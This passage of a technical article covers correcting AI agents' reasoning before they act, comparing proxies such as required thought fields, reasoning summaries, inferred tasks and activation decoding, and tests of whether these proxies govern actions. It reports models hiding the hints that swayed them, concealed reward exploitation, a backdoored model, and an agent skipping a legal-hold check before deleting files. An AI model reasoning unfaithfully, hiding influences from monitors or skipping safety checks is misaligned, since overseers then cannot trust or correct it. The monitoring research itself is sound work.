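The easiest proxy to obtain is a thought that the agent has to write before it can act. The deployer needs no special access for this, because they already define the agent's tools. Each definition includes a schema listing the fields the model must fill in when it calls the tool, and the deployer can add a field for a thought.

The position of the field matters. The obvious choice is to add it to `delete_files`, but a model normally writes a tool's name before the arguments. By the time it reaches the thought, the agent has already decided to delete something. A single tool that wraps all the others avoids this:

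```json
{
  "name": "act",
  "description": "Use this for every step. Fill in the fields in order.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "thought": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "What you are about to do and why, what you have checked, what you have not checked, and whether the step can be undone."
      },
      "tool": {
        "type": "string",
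        "enum": ["list_files", "list_legal_holds", "delete_files"]
      },
      "arguments": {"type": "object"}
    },
    "required": ["thought", "tool", "arguments"]
  }
}
```

When the agent calls `act`, the deployer's software holds the call and sends the thought to the corrector, as it would with visible reasoning. If the corrector rewrites the thought, the software discards the call, puts the new thought in the record, and has the agent call `act` again. If the provider's rules forbid editing the record, the software puts the new thought in a message at the end instead.

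The thought has to come first because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends only on what precedes it. With the thought in front, the action comes from $p(A \mid h, R, P)$, where $h$ is the history, $R$ the hidden reasoning and $P$ the proxy. If the thought comes last, the order of dependence changes:

$$A \sim p(A \mid h, R), \qquad P \sim p(P \mid h, R, A)$$

If the model writes the action first, the thought had no part in choosing it and may simply justify it. The order of fields has no meaning in JSON, the format of the schema above, so a deployer should check the raw output to make sure the model writes the thought first.

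*MadAgents* (Plehn, Schiller and Schmal, 2026) describes a group of agents that run particle-physics simulations. A coordinating agent, the Orchestrator, fills in a `recipient` field, then `reasoning`, then `message`. If the model follows that order, its stated reasoning comes too late to affect which agent gets the job, although it can still affect the instruction that agent receives. This order is fine for explaining the choice to a human reader, but a corrector would need `reasoning` to come first.

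*MadAgents* also has a feature that helps thought correction. The software drops the Orchestrator's hidden reasoning after each turn, because keeping it led the Orchestrator to call the same agent repeatedly with almost identical instructions. Plehn and colleagues added a visible field, `future_note`, where the Orchestrator can write its next few steps. The plan survives only in this note, so a corrector that edited the note would not face an older hidden plan. The Orchestrator could still reason its way back to the original plan on the next turn.

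A tool field can also replace much of a model's hidden reasoning. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) made four closed models reason inside a tool field, and their accuracy was generally close to their accuracy with hidden reasoning. The tool seems to matter, because with hidden reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 60.6% when the same instruction asked for step-by-step reasoning in an ordinary reply. For OpenAI's Astra, the experimenters left hidden reasoning on at low effort, but the provider counted no hidden reasoning tokens in these runs.

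In that situation $R$ is close to empty and $P$ holds most of the thinking, so correcting the field should have a good chance of changing the action. But the provider reports the token count, and good accuracy only shows that the text in the field was useful. The agent might still consider something it never writes down. Providers also have a reason to discourage the technique, because it exposes the kind of reasoning they hide to prevent distillation.

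### What the o3 result is worth

To apply Thought-Aligner to reasoning models, Jiang and colleagues prompted the model to output a field called Thought and gave that field to Thought-Aligner to correct. Otherwise, they summarised the model's reasoning trace and corrected the summary. The second method needs a readable trace, which o3 didn't offer, so o3's result most likely depends on the Thought field.

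On ToolEmu, o3's results were:

| o3 on ToolEmu, % | Safe | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69.4 | 3.4 |
| ShieldAgent | 94.0 | 8.3 |
| Athena | 95.1 | 26.0 |
| Self-Reflection | 95.8 | 7.6 |
| GuardAgent | 96.2 | 9.0 |
| Thought-Aligner, 1.5B | 97.2 | 12.5 |
| Thought-Aligner, 7B | 97.9 | 14.6 |

Every other defence reached at least 94%, so the rise from 69.4% to 97.9% is weaker evidence that correcting a proxy works than it appears. The 7B corrector beat GuardAgent by only two or three of the 144 cases, and Athena was almost as safe as the corrector and considerably more helpful.

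Safety filters also confound the o3 results. Jiang and colleagues used o3 through Microsoft's Azure service, whose own filters cut some runs short. A run that stops early counts as safe and unhelpful because it does no harm but also doesn't do the task. The undefended o3 was helpful in 3.4% of cases, compared with 24% to 38% for the other five undefended models, so something other than its ability was clearly holding it back.

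Jiang and colleagues argue that the filters inflated the safety of some competing defences, and that Thought-Aligner's lead therefore indirectly supports their method. That would follow if the filters interrupted Thought-Aligner's runs less often, and a count of interruptions for each defence would show whether they did.

The defences differ more clearly on Agent-SafetyBench, where o3 scored 86.9% with the 7B corrector and 80.0% with Athena, the next best defence. The filters may have affected this test too. Qwen3-235B-A22B provides clearer evidence because it is an open model, which Azure's filters for OpenAI models shouldn't affect. On ToolEmu, the 7B corrector raised its safety from 50.7% to 95.1% and its helpfulness from 37.5% to 43.1%. With GuardAgent, the next best defence, its safety reached 70.8%. This is good evidence that thought correction works on a reasoning model, but Qwen3's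 reasoning isn't hidden, so the only evidence from Jiang and colleagues on hidden reasoning is from o3.

A required field fails mainly when the agent writes something bland in it. "Deleting the old files as requested" satisfies the schema but gives the corrector very little information. The description in the schema above is meant to prevent this by prompting the agent to state what it has not checked. That prompt may also lead the agent to check, which is welcome, so a deployer who wants to know what the corrector contributes should compare an agent that has both the field and the corrector with one that has only the field.

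### The provider's summary

If a provider offers summaries of the hidden reasoning, the deployer can request one and pass it to the corrector while the tool call waits. This resembles the second method that Jiang and colleagues used, except that the provider writes the summary and decides what to keep. The summary arrives after the agent has decided to call the tool, but in time to stop the call if the deployer runs the tool. Any correction has to reach the agent as a new message.

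Published accounts of what each provider returns don't always agree. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems while they run, lists a display mode in which Anthropic returns the raw reasoning. According to Anthropic's own guide, which is the better authority on Anthropic's product, no mode does this. *Beyond Training* also reports that Google's Vertex AI shows the full thinking process in its console but returns only an encrypted signature to software. A person could use the console to spot-check an agent, but a corrector needs the text through the programming interface.

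Summaries can leave out much of the hidden reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) estimates that the hidden reasoning of Claude models is about five times as long as the summary users see. It also describes one summary of a maths solution that covered only how to format the answer.

We can tell little about what is missing from length alone, since a good summary could keep every important decision in a fifth of the space. The summary about formatting is more worrying. Just before a tool call, an agent may well be working out how to write the arguments. A summary that focused on this would give the corrector nothing to correct, whatever the agent had decided earlier.

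If a summary omits part of the agent's reasoning, the corrector can miss a real error or make a false correction. Suppose the clinic's agent has privately decided to skip the legal-hold register. If the summary leaves this out, the corrector may let the deletion through. If the agent has instead established that the files aren't on hold, but the summary doesn't mention it, the corrector may demand a check the agent has already made.

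Research on monitoring has the same limitation. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tests whether a monitor can detect that a nudge in the prompt changed a model's answer. The monitor read the raw reasoning of four models, but for Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 it read summaries, as any monitor outside Anthropic would have to. Any difference in detection between Claude and the other models could therefore come from the models or from the summaries.

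A deployer can measure the loss more directly with an open model. The deployer can have a second model condense the open model's raw thoughts to a fifth of their length, run the corrector on both versions, and count the unsafe thoughts that the corrector fixes in the original but misses in the summary. The result wouldn't transfer exactly to a provider's summariser, but it would show how sensitive the corrector is to missing detail.

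### Inferring the task from behaviour

Some products return neither the agent's reasoning nor a summary of it. The deployer can still log the agent's actions and ask another model what the agent seems to be trying to achieve. *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) describes the most fully developed example, InferAct, which is designed to catch an agent that has misunderstood its user.

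InferAct needs the user's request, a record of the agent's actions and observations, and the ability to pause the agent. Someone must also list by hand the critical actions, meaning those with serious consequences. InferAct runs only when the agent attempts one of these, so the agent can explore freely until then.

Let $S = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_m, o_m)$ be the actions and observations so far, and let $G$ be the task that the user set. The first step infers a task $\hat{G}$ from the behaviour:

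$$\hat{G} = \text{LLM}_{\text{infer}}(S)$$

The prompt for this step leaves out the user's request. In the shopping test, for instance, it contains the agent's behaviour and two unrelated sample requests that show the usual style. Omitting the user's request is sensible because a model given the request could easily interpret the actions to fit it.

The second step compares the two tasks. It asks whether completing $\hat{G}$ would also fulfil $G$. The comparison runs in one direction only: buying a grey vanity bench with metal legs fulfils a request for a vanity bench, but buying any vanity bench doesn't fulfil a request for a grey one with metal legs. If the answer is no and the action could occur partway through a task, InferAct also asks whether the agent is on the right track. As a procedure:

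```
if the action is not on the critical list: run it
inferred = infer_task(actions, observations)
if completing inferred would fulfil the request: run it
if the action can occur mid-task and the agent is on track: run it
otherwise: alert the user, who decides and sends feedback
```

In one shopping case, a user wanted 66-by-66-inch blackout shades, but the agent selected custom-sized ones. InferAct was the only method in the comparison that detected the mismatch.

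Fang and colleagues tested InferAct on three benchmarks, using GPT-4 Turbo as the agent. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the critical action is clicking "Buy Now". In HotPotQA, where the agent searches Wikipedia to answer questions, the critical action is giving the final answer. In ALFWorld, a household game, the critical actions are cleaning, heating or cooling an object and finishing the task. They used 300 tasks each from WebShop and HotPotQA, and 134 from ALFWorld.

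The measure was macro-F1. An F1 score combines the share of a detector's alerts that are correct with the share of misaligned actions it finds. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for harmless actions, and a perfect result is 1. The table compares the version of InferAct that outputs a probability with the best of five simpler methods. Two of the five are asking a model directly whether the agent's work is correct and rating each step separately.

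| Macro-F1 | GPT-4 Turbo: best other | GPT-4 Turbo: InferAct | GPT-3.5 Turbo: best other | GPT-3.5 Turbo: InferAct | Llama-3-70B: best other | Llama-3-70B: InferAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.540 | 0.570 | 0.489 | 0.544 | 0.487 | 0.619 |
| HotPotQA | 0.624 | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.590 | 0.569 | 0.593 |
| ALFWorld | 0.749 | 0.719 | 0.743 | 0.779 | 0.767 | 0.827 |

InferAct came first in eight of the nine settings, but several margins were small and most of the scores were far from 1. With Llama-3-70B, about three in four of its alerts were correct in WebShop, and two in three in ALFWorld. Compared with asking the model directly, InferAct reduced the total number of missed problems and false alarms from 177 to 86 in WebShop and from 30 to 11 in ALFWorld, but increased it from 61 to 74 in HotPotQA.

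Fang and colleagues found no steady improvement at this as Qwen2.5 models increased in size from 3 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes raised concerns that the benchmark counted as false alarms. For example, after the agent had correctly heated an apple and put it in the fridge, GPT-4 Turbo flagged that the agent might have needed to slice the apple first. In a clinic, a detector that flags possible unstated requirements might be desirable.

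The probability version also needs a threshold for raising an alert, which Fang and colleagues tuned on 50 cases. With Llama-3-70B, the best value was 0.98 for WebShop and 0.49 for HotPotQA, so a deployer can't reuse a threshold from another task. The version that outputs only true or false needs no tuning and averaged 0.624 across all nine settings, compared with 0.655 for the probability version.

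An alert is only useful if it leads to a correction, so Fang and colleagues let the agent retry tasks over three rounds, with feedback on some of the attempts that InferAct flagged. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as the user, wrote the feedback with access to the correct answer. To imitate a person's limited attention, the researchers let it review at most half of the tasks in each round, and false alarms counted toward this limit before correct alerts did.

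| Tasks completed, % | First attempt | With InferAct | With review of every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 30.0 | 47.7 | 57.0 |
| HotPotQA | 57.3 | 70.7 | 80.6 |
| ALFWorld | 64.9 | 85.1 | 87.3 |

InferAct thus gained much of the benefit of full review with at most half as much reviewing. However, the feedback was unusually well informed. In a small check, three people wrote the feedback for 100 WebShop tasks. Success rose from 33% to about 48% with InferAct's probability version and 50% with its true-or-false version, while the best of the simpler detectors reached 47%. Judging by these results, the feedback matters more than the choice between InferAct and a decent alternative.

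Each check in WebShop took 4.1 seconds and cost 1.2 cents with GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 1.2 seconds and 0.3 cents for asking directly. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the accuracy and prices could be quite different today.

A more basic limit is that InferAct looks for departures from the request, so it can miss harm that the request itself leads to. In the clinic example, the agent has listed the old files and is about to delete all 1,200. InferAct would infer the task "delete every file older than two years" and raise no alert, because that is what the clinic asked for. Fang and colleagues assume a clear request and don't claim to handle harmful ones.

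A deployer could keep the first step and replace the second by sending the inferred task to a corrector trained on safety, or to a model that compares the log with the clinic's rules and looks for missing checks. The log shows that the agent never called `list_legal_holds`. This combination is plausible, but InferAct's results are not evidence for it because they measure agreement with the user's request.

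Behaviour also leaves much of an agent's motive unclear. An agent that never thought of legal holds would make the same calls as one that considered them and decided not to bother. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring reasoning may be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) finds a similar gap in models that pass each token through the same layers several times. In several examples from one small model, more passes led to shorter final answers that no longer mentioned the cue behind them, although the reasoning still did.

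### Words from internal activations

The last source requires the model's weights and software that records its activations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. A deployer with this access to an ordinary open model can already read its written thoughts, so decoding is most useful for models that reason without words, or for considerations that a model doesn't write down.

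*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced a method called the Jacobian lens. At each position in a text, a language model keeps one long vector, which each layer updates. After the last layer, a fixed matrix $W_U$ converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Applying $W_U$ directly to vectors from earlier layers tends to produce nonsense because those layers represent information differently, so the lens translates the vectors before applying $W_U$.

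To build it, Anthropic's researchers measure how a small change to the vector $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, would affect the final layer at that position and every later one. They average the result over positions and over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Averaging removes the quirks of any single prompt. What remains is the model's general tendency to put a given piece of internal content into words, now or later. To read a particular activation, the software computes

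$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Those few words are the proxy.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read code with a bug in it, the lens brought up words for the bug. It also showed the model treating suspicious search results as a prompt injection. In safety evaluations, "leverage" and "manipulation" were among the lens's top words even when the model's output didn't mention them. The lens also brought up "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code.

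Anthropic's researchers call the lens approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it finds only concepts that fit in a single token, so "legal hold" could at best appear as fragments such as "legal". Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and those from the last few mainly show the next word. A list of words also has no grammar, so "delete" and "legal" could mean that the agent plans to check for holds or has decided to ignore them.

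Examples show that the lens can detect hidden reasoning, but a deployer also needs to know how often the lens misses it. To estimate this, the deployer could run the clinic's agent many times, include a note about lawsuits among the files in half of the runs, and compare how often words like "legal" rank near the top with and without the note.

Other methods, such as natural language autoencoders, produce sentences. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that these autoencoders pair two models that are trained together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. A poor reconstruction suggests that the description lost information. However, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) warns that natural-language explanations of activations can be incomplete or factually wrong.

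A common objection is that the decoder, the model that describes the activations, may just guess the text the original model was reading and write something plausible from that guess. In the clinic, it could produce "the agent is deleting old files" without learning anything about the agent's reasoning. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence against the strongest version of this objection. It gave identical text to three models that had been fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The same decoder gave a different answer for each model, so it must have picked up something from the activations. The decoder had never seen the fine-tuned versions, which is encouraging for deployers who customise an open model. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains one decoder to serve several models.

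Models that reason without words are harder to read. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) studies two of them, Coconut and CODI. An ordinary model turns its final vector into a token, which becomes its next input. Coconut skips the token and uses the vector as the next input. CODI does the same after passing the vector through a small extra network. Both learn from written reasoning, and Coconut's training replaces the written steps with vectors in stages until none remain.

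Researchers have had some success in reading these vectors. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites a method by Dilgren and Wiegreffe that recovers part of the intermediate calculations in Coconut and CODI, but only for maths. It also cites Ramjee, who trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) on a Coconut-style model with a hidden backdoor. The probe detected misaligned reasoning even when the output looked fine. Such a probe could tell a deployer when to stop an agent, but it wouldn't give a corrector a thought to rewrite.

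A deployer who has the weights might also be able to make the correction without text. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) shifts a model's reasoning vectors in directions found with probes, and improves its reasoning without retraining it. The Jacobian lens can similarly be used to swap one concept for another inside an activation. To use this in the clinic, someone would have to find the direction that means "check the hold register", then show that shifting the agent's vectors in that direction makes it call the right tool. A corrector that writes sentences doesn't supply such a direction.

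### Four proxies for one deletion

Suppose that the clinic's agent has requested `delete_files(all 1,200)`, that it never thought about legal holds, and that the software is holding the call. The proxies might look like this (the wording is invented for illustration):

| Source | Proxy | Reveals that the agent ignored the hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Required field | "I will delete all 1,200 files because they are over two years old. I have checked only their age. Deletion is permanent." | Yes, because the agent admits that it checked nothing else |
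| Provider's summary | "Found 1,200 files past the age limit and prepared the deletion request." | No |
| Task inferred from behaviour | "Delete every file older than two years from the shared drive." | No, and it matches the request |
| Words decoded from activations | "delete, old, files, permanent" | No |

A corrector could still act on the first three. As in the original clinic example, a plan to delete old clinical records is enough to prompt the reminder about holds. A proxy therefore has to make the plan clear, but it doesn't have to reveal the mistake. The decoded words are too fragmentary for a corrector trained on whole sentences, so another model would have to turn them into a thought first, and it might add ideas that weren't in the agent's reasoning.

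The agent might instead have thought of legal holds and decided that the clinic's instruction overrode them. The inferred task would stay the same, because the actions are the same. The summary and the required field might each include the decision or omit it. The decoded words might now include "legal", which would be the only sign of the decision if the agent had written nothing about it. Reminding this agent that some files may be on hold would not be enough, because it already considered that. The corrected thought has to state that a legal hold takes priority over the instruction to clear the drive.

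## Testing whether a proxy thought governs the action

After the corrector rewrites a proxy, the clinic's files are safe only if the agent acts on the new text. A proxy predicts the action if a reader can use it to tell what the agent will do next, and it controls the action if changing the proxy changes what the agent does. A proxy that predicts the action is enough for monitoring an agent, but correction needs one that controls it. Even a proxy that predicts well may not control the action, because hidden reasoning can produce both.

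With $h$ again standing for the history, $P$ for the proxy and $A$ for the action, the proxy predicts if

$$p(A \mid h, P) \neq p(A \mid h).$$

It controls if, for two texts $P_1$ and $P_2$ that call for different actions,

$$p(A \mid h, \text{do}(P = P_1)) \neq p(A \mid h, \text{do}(P = P_2)).$$

The term $\text{do}(P = P_1)$ means that someone outside the agent inserted that text. A deployer can estimate the probabilities in the first line from records of ordinary runs, but needs an experiment to estimate those in the second.

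An omission test checks whether the proxy leaves out something that influenced the agent. A prediction test checks whether the proxy helps a reader predict the action. An edit test changes the proxy and checks whether the action changes too, so it is the only one of the three that measures whether the proxy controls the action. Researchers describe all three as measures of faithfulness, which is one reason the tests' results seem to conflict.

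### The omission test

1. Run the agent up to a chosen step several times and record its action.
2. Run it again with one added influence that should push it towards a particular different action.
3. Keep only the runs in which the agent switched to that action.
4. Count how many of the proxies in those runs mention the influence.

In the clinic, the deployer could add a note to the file listing saying that the drive will be full by noon. Suppose the agent normally checks the hold register before deleting files but skips that check when it sees the note. If its proxy thought gives the age of the files as the only reason for deleting them, the proxy has left out the time pressure.

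*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the short history of this design. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted biasing features in prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint influenced its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When training had taught a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. These low rates may still be an improvement on older models, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention planted cues significantly more often than models without reasoning training.

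Young then ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and a run counted only if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of these runs, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

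Models acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation 35.5% of the time. The last figure is the most worrying for agents, because much of an agent's history consists of its own earlier decisions.

The scores also depend heavily on the scoring method. A second method, which combined keyword rules with three other judge models, gave an overall rate of 82.6% for the same cases. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A single omission rate therefore deserves little weight. It is more informative for a deployer to compare two proxies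 for the same agent, using the same hints and judge.

Using a rougher keyword search, Young found that on average about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A deployer who could see only the final answers would have missed most of these mentions. However, Young's prompt told the models to select an answer and didn't ask what had influenced them, so requiring them to fill in a field about their influences might work better.

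OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, so results from older models may not apply to the newest ones.

If an agent scores low on this test, a corrector will sometimes have nothing to correct. Even if the agent scores high, editing the proxy may not change anything, because the agent could be reporting its reasons accurately after making up its mind.

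### The prediction test

1. Save the history, the proxy and the action at a few hundred steps.
2. Give another model the history alone and have it forecast the action.
3. Give a fresh copy of that model the history and the proxy, and have it forecast again.
4. Compare the two accuracies.

Suppose the forecasts are right 60% of the time without the proxy and 80% of the time with it. The proxy has then added 20 points out of a possible 40, or half of the available improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this fraction the normalised simulatability gain:

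$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

The simple version of the test is flawed because a proxy that reads "I will delete all 1,200 files" reveals the action but not how the agent decided on it. Mayne and colleagues avoid this by having the reader predict what the model would do in a similar case. For the clinic, the deployer could ask the reader to predict whether the agent would still delete the files if one of the folders were named "Litigation". A proxy that states the agent's real criteria should help the reader answer, but one that states only the action should not.

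Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patient profiles that differ in one or two features. Each model gave a yes-or-no answer to the first case and explained it. Five other models then predicted its answer to the second case, with and without the explanation. The explanations made these predictions more accurate for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which is 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

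They also found that 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five forecasters got the second case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures, but when the genders were swapped, it swerved into the four men.

A model's own explanation was more useful than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This is a reason to prefer a thought the agent states itself to one an outside system infers. But the models in this study answered questions without using tools, so the size of the advantage may differ for agents.

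For agents, the closest evidence is *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025), a study of how often thoughts and actions match. Bouzenia and Pradel examined 120 trajectories from three bug-fixing agents (RepairAgent, OpenHands and AutoCodeRover) and labelled by hand whether each action followed from the thought before it.

| Steps where the action did not match the thought, % | All runs | Successful runs | Failed runs |
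|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| OpenHands | 3.2 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| AutoCodeRover | 3.7 | 0.0 | 4.8 |

Mismatches are rare per step, but OpenHands averaged 29 steps per task, so it had roughly one mismatch per task. A single mismatch can also waste many steps. RepairAgent once found a plausible fix, set out to refine it and submitted an empty fix instead. The run continued to step 38, although the correct fix had been available at step 6.

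Bouzenia and Pradel write that even one mismatch between a thought and an action can make a run fail, though they acknowledge that their analysis doesn't establish causes. One of the 10 successful RepairAgent runs contained a mismatch, compared with 12 of the 30 failed ones, but the failed runs were almost twice as long and so had more opportunities for one. The study also doesn't show that the thoughts control the actions, because the two would match just as well if the agent decided privately and then merely announced its decisions.

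Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, come close to measuring prediction and control side by side. They had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small text maze, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. A program reading the model's activations could predict fairly well how firmly the model favoured one move over the others. But when the researchers shifted those activations in a direction associated with a different move, the model chose that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for shifts in a random direction. The comparison is imperfect because the program predicted how firmly the model favoured a move, while the shifts were meant to change which move it favoured. Still, the result suggests that being able to decode an agent's activations may not be enough to correct the agent through them.

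### The edit test

1. Choose a sample of steps and save the agent's state at each one, in a copy of the environment where mistakes do no harm.
2. For each step, write an edited proxy that calls for a specific different action.
3. Write a paraphrase of the original proxy that keeps its meaning.
4. Resume the agent from the saved state once with each text, and record the actions.
5. Count the actions that change as the edit directs, and the actions that change under the paraphrase.

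An agent's action may change after an edit because the model samples its words at random, or because any rewording affects it. Without the paraphrase as a control, the deployer would attribute those changes to the meaning of the edit.

Suppose the clinic tests 200 steps. With the edited proxy, 150 actions change as directed, and with the paraphrase, 20 change:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{150}{200} - \frac{20}{200} = 75\% - 10\% = 65 \text{ percentage points}$$

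With 200 independent steps, the margin of error is about 7 to 9 points, depending on how much the two sets of changed steps overlap. It is larger if many steps come from the same task, so a deployer should spread the sample over many tasks. The subtraction slightly understates the proxy's influence, because it counts every change under the paraphrase but only the directed changes under the edit. If only 5 of the 20 actions that changed under the paraphrase had changed to the one the edit called for, counting only directed changes in both cases would give 72.5 points.

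*Why2Speak* (2026), which trains models to decide whether to intervene, uses narrower controls. It compares complete reasoning with truncated reasoning and with neutral filler. The comparison with filler shows whether a model depends on the content of the reasoning or only on having some text in that position.

The test should copy the planned deployment as closely as possible. If the provider doesn't allow edits and corrections have to arrive as new messages, the test should deliver the edited proxy the same way, with the sealed reasoning still in place. The edits should also resemble real corrections. An agent may obey an order such as "call `list_legal_holds` now" far more reliably than it acts on "some files may be under a legal hold", which leaves it to work out what to do. Most of the edits should point towards caution, since a model with safety training may accept those and resist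 edits in the opposite direction.

### What a small effect would mean

A correction prevents harm only if the corrector rewrites the thought and the agent follows the new one. If the corrector rewrites 90% of the thoughts that lead to unsafe actions, an effect of 65 points would prevent roughly 0.90 × 0.65, or 59%, of those actions. An effect of 5 points would prevent only 4.5%, and rewriting every such thought would raise that to just 5%.

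If a test shows that the proxy thought doesn't govern the action, a deployer shouldn't rely on editing the proxy. If the proxy still predicts well, it can serve as an alarm that makes the software hold an action, but the correction has to apply to something that does determine what happens, such as the plan or the tool call. Leaving an ineffective corrector in place could do harm, because the record would show a reassuring thought next to each unsafe action, and a reviewer who read only the thoughts would see nothing wrong.

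The two rates behind the effect also matter. Suppose one agent changes its action in 20% of cases under the edit and 5% under the paraphrase, while another does so in 75% and 60%. Both have an effect of 15 percentage points. The first agent mostly ignores its proxy, while the second is so unstable that rewording alone changes its action in most cases, which is a problem in itself.

Training may make the agent's decisions depend more on its reasoning. One experiment in *Why2Speak* encourages this by adding a bonus of 0.3 to the reward of 1 for a correct decision if the model would have decided differently with its reasoning cut short.

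### Experiments that edit the reasoning

Okcu and colleagues found that text influenced the model in their maze far more than the activation shifts did. They took part of the model's reasoning from one decision and placed it after the prompt for another, choosing pairs in which the model had made different moves. When they then forced the model to choose, it gave the move that went with the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 60% to 67%, compared with 13% to 17% for the move it had originally made for that prompt.

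They also added a single sentence to the model's own reasoning, saying that its second-choice move was the correct one. They grouped the results by the probability that the model had been giving to the move it would eventually make:

| Probability of the eventual move before the edit | Model switched to the suggested move, % |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100 |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5 |
| 85% to 95% | 90.0 |
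| 95% or more | 62.5 |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. Even when the model had almost settled on a move, a single non-neutral sentence could usually change it.

The model's preference typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the reasoning eventually stated a choice outright, the preference had almost always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens. A corrector who edits the reasoning only after reading "I will move left" therefore usually has to overcome a firm preference.

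These figures are close to a best case because Okcu and colleagues edited the actual reasoning of an open model, named the move they wanted, and forced an immediate choice among four moves. A deployer editing a proxy usually has none of those advantages. In three cases, the model also correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway, so an accurate statement doesn't always produce the right action.

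Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared editing a model's written reasoning with a more direct intervention. Their tasks were chains of two to six lookups among invented facts, so the models couldn't answer from memory. In the text test, they replaced the name the model had written at one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Qwen3-4B then gave the answer implied by the new name in 88.2% of cases.

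The second test left the text unchanged and replaced the model's activations at that name with activations from a run with a different name. This produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the same activations were placed at a random position. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 67.6% with edited text and 54.8% with replaced activations.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that testing a model by editing its text overstates its faithfulness. They suggest that the model may reread the altered transcript and follow it, even if the original words played little part in its computation. The gap was largest on the easiest tasks, at 20 points for tasks with two lookups and 7 for tasks with six. This is a good reason not to treat the edit test as a measure of honesty, but when the aim is correction, the agent is supposed to reread the altered text and follow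 it.

There is weaker evidence that a stated thought may not govern the action. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the logic of a GPT-4o-based agent's first reasoning step and let the agent continue to an answer. The answer stayed essentially the same for 92% of general-knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, but for only 20% of mathematical ones. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions but reports results for only 30, so these percentages are very imprecise.

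The pattern still makes sense. An agent that already knows the answer to a question can notice that a planted step is false and return to what it knows, while the result of a calculation depends more on the earlier steps. Okcu and colleagues forced their model to choose at once, so it had no chance to recover in this way. An agent that reasons in private after a correction has that chance. In the clinic, the correction's effect then depends largely on whether it is believable. The agent has no reason to reject a true reminder about legal holds, but it might well ignore a corrector that insisted the files were new.

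The same kind of test applies to models that control physical machines. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which an observer can assess from recorded reasoning, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires an intervention to test. Its example intervention changes a vehicle's stated manoeuvre from "lane keeping" to "turn right". If the statement controls the vehicle, the vehicle should turn right.

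### Whether ReAct's thoughts do any work

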